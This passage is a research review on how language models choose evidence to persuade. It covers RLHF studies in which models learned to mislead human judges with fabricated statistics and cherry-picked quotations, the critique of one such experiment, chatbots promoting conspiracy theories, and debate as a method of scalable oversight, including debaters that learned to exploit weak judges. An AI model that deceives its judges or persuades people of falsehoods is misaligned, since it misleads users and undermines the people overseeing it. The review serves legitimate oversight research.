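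With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more by choosing an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three sevenths of the innocent:

| Out of 100 defendants | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
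| Investigation points to guilt | 30 | 30 |
| Investigation points to innocence | 0 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

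The judge's beliefs are accurate throughout. Her average belief in guilt is 60% × ½ + 40% × 0 = 30%, the same as before the investigation. But she still makes only 70 correct decisions out of 100, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

Unravelling can't help her because the prosecutor has no results to hide. He commits to the investigation before knowing what it will find, and the missing evidence was never collected. Antic and Chakraborty recount a historical case that falls between hiding evidence and not collecting it. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, denied reports of lingering radiation sickness by citing Geiger counter surveys that found negligible fallout at ground zero. The likely cause of the sickness was gamma radiation, which would have taken more elaborate tests to detect, and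 historians contend that Groves had known of radiation's health effects since 1943.

A company that decides which sources its assistant searches and when the assistant stops searching also shapes the evidence before anyone asks a question. Those rules could favor a conclusion even if the company published them and reported every result.

The judge can limit the damage by demanding more certainty. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor can get at most 30 ÷ 0.9, or about 33, convictions per 100. Making facts easier to check helps less reliably. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender addressing many readers, some of whom will take the trouble to check what they hear. When checking becomes easier, the sender's best strategy is to disclose less, because strong public beliefs prompt more checking.

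### Language models in the prosecutor's game

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play prosecutor and judge in ordinary language. They replaced the investigation with a choice of which existing evidence to present, which brings the game closer to evidence selection. Their method searched for instructions that gave each model the best results against the other. The prosecutor learned to withhold or blur information and sometimes to describe innocent defendants as guilty, so the study did not test cherry-picking alone.

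When the same judge played several rounds and could see the history, the prosecutor tended to be honest at first, then learned that deception worked better, and later that too much deception led the judge to retaliate. Deception settled at a fairly low rate. Readers who meet the same selector repeatedly and learn how earlier cases turned out therefore have some power over the selector. Users of a search assistant seldom get that feedback on the questions where they most need help.

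A judge could also set terms in advance by credibly promising to acquit everyone unless the investigation was fully informative. The prosecutor would then be better off running a fully informative investigation and getting 30 convictions than getting none. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that the prosecutor's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal, and that a judge who understands the game can answer with a rule of her own. Only two of the five language models it tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reproduced known theoretical results well enough for the main test. Those two played long-term persuasion games much as they played bargaining games.

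Models can also learn through training to select evidence that persuades. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a sender model for moving a receiver model towards a chosen position on a debatable claim, whether or not the claim was true. Reinforcement learning made even a small model, with three billion parameters, significantly more persuasive, and the gains carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

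There is less evidence about whether models allow for what was left out. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey in three installments, starting with the strongest evidence for either the prosecution or the defense. Without special instructions, the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with those of a Bayesian reader, and the smaller models' beliefs correlated less. But all the evidence came out by the third installment, so the models never had to infer what a selector had withheld.

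## Does training for persuasion make wrong answers harder to reject?

Readers can correct for a selector's aim only if they know it, and training on human approval can give a model an aim that its developers never chose. Optimists expect such training to raise approval of right answers at least as much as approval of wrong ones, while pessimists expect approval of wrong answers to rise more. Measuring both approval rates before and after training should show which group is right for the model and kind of question tested.

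### The same wrong answers with better arguments

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, and questions from QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (some 3,800 words). For each question, the researchers kept the right option and the wrong option with the most votes from earlier readers. The model picked one and wrote an argument for it, which could include quotations.

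After the model learned to imitate human-written arguments, Wen and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning in two separate runs. One run used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on roughly 8,500 arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other used a reward model trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models.

The team hired 45 judges, including teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial round. They saw the question, both options, the passage, and the model's answer and argument. They had three minutes to decide which option was right, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They did not know whether an argument came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The test covered 250 questions.

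| | QuALITY reward, before | QuALITY reward, after | Arena reward, before | Arena reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Incorrect verdicts on all answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

Total approval rose by 6.0 points with the QuALITY reward and 9.4 points with the Arena reward, while the share of right answers stayed at about half. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model argued for the same wrong answer both times, and the rise of about 24 points in the false positive rate must have come from its arguments.

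The second row of the table, which also covers right answers, is more worrying. When half of the answers are right, the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones equals 1 − 2 × the error rate. With the QuALITY reward, this difference went from about 14 points in favor of right answers to 17 points in favor of wrong ones, so the judges ended up doing worse than chance. With the Arena reward, right answers' lead shrank from about 18 points to 4.

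Error rates rose for 71% of the judges with the QuALITY reward and for 76% with the Arena reward, so the result was not caused by a few gullible judges. Judges also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. In a parallel experiment where judges had ten minutes to test computer programs, false positives rose similarly, from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read 3,800 words, but the judges had only three, and they used all three both before and after training. They could check a quotation or skim part of the story, but they had to rely on the model for the rest, much like someone who sees only selected passages. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their results don't show how much of the rise would remain if judges had time to read the whole story.

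### Invented quotations and real ones

The false positive rates don't separate cherry-picking from other ways of making a wrong answer convincing. Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the judges' comments to see what training had changed. The model tended to invent evidence both before and after training, but before training the inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Judges found the inventions more convincing after training. One argument about open-access publishing included statistics that Wen and colleagues class as fabricated, and a judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

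The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which revealed the error. Its faulty reasoning about cause and effect also became harder to spot. Both changes are unrelated to which passages it quoted.

One example of cherry-picking comes from a science-fiction story about robots called Belphins. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that the Belphins were an alien race. The earlier version supported this with a line about everybody being happy, and a judge noticed that the line had no bearing on whether the Belphins were robots. The trained version quoted text that placed their origin beyond the stars, and a judge wrote that this "provides the evidence needed". Robots could also come from the stars, so the quote doesn't rule them out, but a reader with three minutes may not notice this.

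Wen and colleagues illustrate fabrication with three examples and cherry-picking with this one. They didn't count how often each occurred, so we can't divide the 24 points between the two. The distinction matters for any defense because software that checks quotations word for word, as GopherCite's did, would have caught the invented quotations but accepted the line about the stars.

### How much of the passage the model saw

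Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. During reinforcement learning, the software cut the model's input to 482 tokens, so the model saw only the start of each passage. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare these fragments with the full passages, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the fragments lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models saw no passage. The starting model that Wen's team released chose option B 88.5% of the time, which suggests it was mostly guessing.

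If a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognize it, the model can raise its reward only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues argue that no developer would want to train a model this way, so we can learn little about ordinary RLHF from the experiment. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long article, and that training software commonly truncates inputs. The first point has some merit, since GopherCite's reward model didn't see the whole document either. But GopherCite itself read its search results and could learn to answer correctly from them. Wen and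 colleagues had also presented their setup as standard practice without mentioning either limitation.

The shortened passages are an even bigger problem for evidence selection. In training, the model saw only the first tenth of a story, so it couldn't learn to choose well from the rest. It had to use the opening or make something up, which means the experiment mainly tests bluffing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena reward, this time showing the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. The share of right answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So part of the original result depended on the older model or its instructions.

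This replication had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Training could have made wrong answers both less common and more convincing. If the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, then out of 100 answers, people would have accepted 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterwards. They would have accepted slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but each wrong answer would have been much harder to reject.

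The critique casts less doubt on the result for computer programs. The software cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this and similar faults explained most of that effect. However, programs contain no quoted evidence, so this result is less relevant to passage selection than the study's other, less reliable result.

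### Explanations written for wrong answers

Models can also defend wrong answers on request, without special training. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) hand-picked the wrong option closest to being right for each of 500 commonsense questions. They told three chatbots to convince an audience that this option was "definitely correct". Paid raters scored how convincing the option was before and after reading the explanation, using 1, 3 or 5. The average score rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT's. The researchers call this effect adversarial helpfulness.

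The size of the effect is uncertain. Before any explanation, scores for the same wrong options ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, a larger difference than any explanation produced. The study also didn't include explanations of right answers for comparison, so it can't show whether right answers had an advantage.

Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the persuasive techniques in each explanation. It found selective evidence in 67% to 79% of the explanations of commonsense answers, depending on the chatbot, and selective presentation of facts in 67% to 72%. One question asks what the government sometimes has too much of. The right answer is "control", but ChatGPT argued for "trouble" by listing the conflicts and challenges that governments face. These techniques resemble cherry-picking, except that the chatbots had no source to pick from. They chose what to emphasize from general knowledge, and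 were instructed not to admit that other options were possible.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers to 100 questions from two datasets, CommonsenseQA and Social IQA (which is about everyday social situations). For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the right answer, and did the same for one wrong answer. People rated how plausible each answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 new ratings. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

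| Argument shown | Social IQA, right | Social IQA, wrong | CommonsenseQA, right | CommonsenseQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguing for an answer made it seem more plausible if it was wrong, but less plausible if it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers begin to doubt that an answer is obvious when someone argues that it is plausible. Arguments against an answer reduced plausibility most for right answers, partly because those had seemed more plausible to begin with.

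Right answers still scored higher on average than wrong ones in every row, but every kind of argument narrowed the gap. On CommonsenseQA, the gap shrank from 1.94 points to 1.05 when each answer came with an argument in its favor, and to 1.46 when readers saw both arguments.

Seventeen language models rated the same answers. Unlike people, they rated right answers higher after reading arguments for them, by an average of 0.25 to 0.42 points on a five-point scale. Wrong answers gained more, 0.82 to 1.03 points on average. Right answers had less room to rise, so the larger gain doesn't prove that the models found the arguments for wrong answers better. But a developer who uses a model as a judge and shows it one-sided arguments can expect the scores of right and wrong answers to move closer together.

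People could already answer the questions in Palta's study from experience, so they could learn almost nothing from an argument for the right answer. A reader who hasn't seen the inspector's report on the fire, however, can learn something from a sentence about the wiring. On the 2019 exam questions, a single quoted sentence raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Palta's finding that support can backfire probably applies best when the reader already knows the answer.

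### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested training for persuasion on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models.

Their most effective training method resembled WebGPT's selection from 64 drafts. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. Among open models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The method also made a small model with eight billion parameters as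 persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and did not measurably change how persuasive the models were. Choosing replies for their predicted effect on the reader, however, reduced accuracy.

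The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

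Models that made more claims also got a larger share of them wrong. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. OpenAI's further training had a larger effect than the researchers' method. The March version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

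However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

This suggests that a persuader with enough facts to choose from can persuade people without lying. In the most persuasive conditions, chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The strongest persuaders therefore also made more accurate claims, roughly 15 or 16 per conversation, which is about three times the average condition's five.

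The study doesn't show whether those true statements were a fair sample, because the fact-checkers scored each claim separately and did not look for counterevidence that the chatbot had left out. Political opinions also have no answer key, so the study has no false positive rate to compare with Wen's. The results show that selecting replies for persuasion can make a model less accurate, but not that it makes people worse at rejecting wrong answers.

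### Can newer models persuade people of falsehoods?

Conspiracy theories come closer to having right and wrong answers. Costello and colleagues found that standard GPT-4o could raise belief in a theory about as much as it could lower it. They then repeated the experiment with 1,272 people and four newer models, and allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale for three of these models.

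| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The truth had no consistent advantage. Claude and Grok moved people slightly further towards the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the opposite. Claude told the fewest falsehoods and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is consistent with the finding that lies added little to political persuasion.

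The fourth model, GPT-5.2, promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it was told to. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. Whether a model argued for a falsehood therefore mattered much more than any weakness in the case it could make.

Some results favor the optimists. In the experiment with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims also lowered belief in the theories to about six points below where it had started. But this kind of correction works by rebutting false claims, and a case built from cherry-picked evidence may not contain any.

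Of the conditions in these experiments, the one that limited GPT-4o to accurate claims comes closest to testing evidence selection. In the conversations where the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it was without the limit. If that figure is taken at face value, banning lies removed about a third of the chatbot's power to promote a theory, and choosing and arranging true claims accounted for most of the rest.

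That estimate could be too high or too low. A few of the claims were still false, which would make selection look stronger than it was. But Costello and colleagues instructed the chatbot to be accurate as well as persuasive, so it may have included caveats that someone set on cherry-picking would leave out. The chatbot also had no fixed source, so nobody could list the evidence it had omitted. The researchers only gave the chatbot instructions and did not train any model to persuade with true claims, so their results can't show whether more training would make selection more effective.

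### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines training for persuasion, a restriction to quoting real passages, and human readers deciding between right and wrong answers. The 2019 evidence agents from Perez and colleagues came closest, because they could only quote and people judged the results. But the study compared different agents and did not follow one agent as training made it more persuasive. Wei and colleagues trained models to persuade from a fixed set of evidence, but the models wrote their own text and learned to misrepresent the evidence.

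A direct test would run as follows:

1. Give a current model the whole source, and let it show readers only a few exact quotations, with no words of its own.
2. Assign it the right answer to some questions and a wrong answer to others.
3. Train it to choose quotations that make readers accept the assigned answer, and save copies of the model at several stages.
4. Show people the quotations that each copy picks for the same questions and answers, and record how often they accept right and wrong answers. Show other readers no quotations, or quotations that a selector picked without knowing the answers.

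If training multiplied the odds of acceptance by more for right answers than for wrong ones, the optimists would be right about that kind of source. If wrong answers gained more, the choice of passages would have to be the cause, because the selector could not invent evidence or argue. Also testing a version that lets the model write an argument around its quotations would show how much the argument contributes.

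Running the test both with a three-minute limit and with no limit would show how much the results depend on readers being hurried, provided that some readers could open the full source. The test would not need to be large. In 2019, the best learned agent succeeded 31% of the time with wrong RACE answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 41%, researchers would need about 360 independent judgments of wrong answers for each copy of the model. Perez and colleagues collected 1,500 for each agent on RACE, though these were not fully independent.

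## Does evidence for both sides make readers more accurate?

Supporters of debate expect that adding a rival selector to such a test would lead readers to reject more wrong answers. Researchers have tested this since 2022, and the results seem to conflict. Two studies found no benefit, several found gains of around ten points, and in the most recent ones the result depends on which models take part. Much of the conflict arises because the teams used different comparisons.

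Many of these experiments use QuALITY, the reading questions used in Wen's study, and draw mostly on its science-fiction stories. Readers again choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

### Quotations helped, but arguments added nothing

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and included one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, whether or not it was correct.

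The 194 judges then had 90 seconds with the whole story to choose an answer. They rotated through three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with quotations for both answers, and the story with both quotations and arguments. Clicking on a quotation opened the story at that point. Judges did best with the story and quotations, and worst with the story alone. Adding the arguments did not clearly help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments, which is reasonable because half of the arguments defended a wrong answer.

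One round may be too short for a debate to work, since neither writer had answered the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers rebutted each of the original arguments. The 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They could all see the story and the quotations for both answers, and only the arguments varied.

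| | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment, right | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| First judgment, wrong | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| Second judgment, right | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Second judgment, wrong | 17.5% | 20.7% |

Judges abstained in the remaining cases. The small disadvantage of reading arguments could easily be due to chance. It disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain, which brought the error rate to 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them.

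Both studies found that arguments don't help readers who already have quotations for both answers. The papers' titles say that debate doesn't help, but even the readers who saw no arguments had these quotations. The first study also compared readers who had the quotations with readers who had only the story, and found that the quotations helped. They may have helped simply by showing hurried readers where to look.

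### When readers cannot open the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read the story but showed the judge only what the debaters wrote and quoted. The debaters were mostly students from New York University's debate team. Software marked the quotations that matched the story word for word. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 of quotation. Judges could question both sides and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

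The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and had twice as much space per turn as a debater.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden story and the quotation checks but used GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. The table shows how often judges were right in the two studies.

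| Advisers and judges | No adviser | One adviser | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: people advising people | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael: GPT-4 advising people | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan: GPT-4 Turbo advising people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan: GPT-4 Turbo advising a model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In Michael's human debates, judges saw on average only 3.5% of the story. Their accuracy still came within nine percentage points of 92.5%, which the researchers estimated was the highest achievable on these questions.

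When a human consultant defended a wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. These judges knew the consultant might be lying, could ask questions, and saw more of the story than the judges of debates did (5.8%). Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly 25 consultancies in which the judge chose wrongly and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found that this was the most common error in their own consultancies. Leaving out the deciding passage therefore misled some judges even though they were looking for it.

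In a debate, the opposing debater can supply that passage, so debates went wrong for other reasons. In 46% of Michael's debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A debate could have both faults. In a quarter of these wrongly judged debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

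The exception in the table is GPT-4 in 2023. Judges were no more accurate after its debates than after its consultancies. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and it was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges accepted only 74% of the right answers it argued for but rejected 87% of the wrong ones, which left little for an opponent to expose.

The ten-point lead in Michael's human debates is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The team also added consultancy months after it began collecting debates, so the two groups differ in timing as well as format. The result from Khan's human judges is firmer, with *p* = 0.001 for judges who read a finished transcript.

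### Which part of a debate helps

A debate gives the reader evidence for the other answer, an argument built on that evidence, and replies to the first side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, came close to separating these. They used hidden stories again, small models as advisers and a version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and presented the cases in four ways:

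| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser's case | 68% |
| Each adviser's case separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together, neither written in reply to the other | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

Readers were nine points more accurate with debate than with one adviser, and seven of those points came from reading both cases, before either side replied. Readers were as accurate with one-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, as with two-turn debates.

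Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found no significant change in accuracy when they cut their debates from three turns to one. In Khan's study, extra rounds did not help the strongest model judge, and rounds beyond the second made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably less accurate. Khan's human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or only read the transcript.

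These findings help explain why Parrish and Michael reached opposite conclusions. Michael's team suggested three reasons for its better result: its debates could go on longer, its judges could ask questions, and its judges could not see the story. The later experiments give little support to the first two, though most of the evidence on length comes from model judges. The hidden story could still explain the difference, and so could the comparison each study made. Parrish's judges without arguments had quotations for both answers, while Michael's judges without a debate heard from only one side. Both results are consistent with readers gaining from seeing the other side's evidence and gaining little from the arguing.

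Khan and colleagues also ran the closest existing test of selected passages, in which advisers could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, whether it heard from one adviser or two. This supports the optimists, because it suggests that the correct side has the greatest advantage when advisers can only quote. The judge probably didn't know the stories, since it scored only 48% without help. But nobody has repeated this comparison with human judges, who in a 2019 study were much less confident than models when they read single selected sentences.

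Wording affects people even when both sides stick to the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who was guilty in detective stories that the judges had not read. Each side opened with facts that favored its case, and neither could invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's later turns to include jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to rely on whatever the judge had seen first. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Seeing both sides' evidence did not cancel the effect. The average rewrite would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only those that had swayed at least one of six test models.

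### What happens when advisers become more persuasive

In the hidden-story experiments, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate, as pessimists expect, when the adviser was a consultant with no opponent. When advisers debated each other, greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive by generating up to 32 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that a model without access to the story found most convincing.

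In consultancy, selecting drafts helped advisers with wrong answers more than advisers with right ones. The researchers suggest that because chatbots are trained to be honest, they start out good at defending right answers and have more to learn about defending wrong ones. In debate, the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, apparently because a skilled honest debater makes better use of the story against its opponent.

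Kenton's team tested this on more kinds of questions and found a weaker effect. Stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy only slightly, and choosing the best of four drafts didn't raise it at all.

Arnesen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to win debates against copies of itself, rather than only choosing between its drafts. At each of its turns, the model wrote two speeches. The researchers ran the debate to the end with each speech and recorded how confident the judge was in the model's answer. They then trained the model to favour the speech that made the judge more confident, without using the answer key.

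The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. A model trained as a lone consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the consultant's figure varied so much that the trend is barely significant. Of the words the consultant quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so, as with the 2019 search agents, much of what they had learned worked on one judge and not on others.

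This is the best evidence that a rival changes what training rewards, but the four-point gain is modest and comes from a small model answering questions about stories. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two later studies with differing results. Kenton and other colleagues reported in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task properly, compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

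### If a single adviser is usually right

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the experimenters make the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time, whereas a real search assistant usually tries to give the right answer. How much this difference matters depends on how much less accurate readers become when a rival argues against an adviser who was right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to compare how accurate people were with one adviser and with two opposing ones. People judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, both before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which cited reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 sessions with two opposing advisers and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in the 448 sessions with one.

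The average for consultancy combines two large effects. The share of judges who agreed with the lone adviser rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right, and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. After a debate, judges chose the wrong side about 30% of the time. Debate therefore roughly halved acceptance of wrong answers compared with a lone adviser, but it also reduced acceptance of right ones from 84% to 70%.

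If *p* is the share of questions on which a lone adviser is right, its readers' accuracy is

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*),

which equals debate's 70.1% when *p* is about 0.7. On these figures, readers would do better overall with a single adviser that was right more than 70% of the time, although they would still accept most of its mistakes. The calculation assumes that people trust a usually reliable adviser no more than they trusted this one. If they trusted it more, they would accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones.

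Kenton's results fit this pattern. The researchers looked separately at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. When judges couldn't see the article, they were more accurate overall with a lone adviser than with a debate, because the adviser had read the article and usually picked the right answer. But judges found it about equally convincing when it had picked the wrong one. When it faced an opponent, they were somewhat less likely to accept its right answers and much more likely to reject its wrong ones.

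When a model is trained on judges' approval, the second effect matters more than overall accuracy, because the model gets no extra reward for correcting mistakes that judges would approve anyway.

### When the reader can see the whole task

Only three of the nine tasks in Kenton's study had a hidden article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with a single consultant assigned a side at random. But compared with the judge answering alone, debate reliably improved accuracy only when the article was hidden. In the other tasks it made little difference, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

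In the hidden-article tasks, the researchers also let each judge read the article. Every judge, including the weakest, was more accurate with the article than with a debate. Debate can partly make up for not reading a source, but reading the source is better for anyone who has time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most recent study of tasks with nothing hidden. One model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model acts as a critic, stating whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to defend an answer it rejects, so the comparison with a lone adviser is fairer than in the earlier work.

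Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models:

| Advisers | Judge | Did the critic help? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | No |

In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions. This is a better trade-off than in Rahman's study, probably because this critic could agree with a correct solution instead of having to attack it.

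The critic helped only where it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the successful pairings, judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the cases the researchers reviewed. The judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it often summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The same two pairings met neither condition, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone, and Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

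Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. A developer could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the debate.

None of this evidence comes from tests with hidden passages. Elasky's judge sees the entire problem and the proposed solution, so the critic can only point to a mistake that the judge could have found alone, such as an input that makes the program fail. A reader who sees only three quotations cannot find a fourth by reasoning, so the rival has to supply it, and the reader has to be able to trust that it is real. In the hidden-story experiments, readers could trust the quotations because software checked them. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story.

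### Weak judges and readers with opinions

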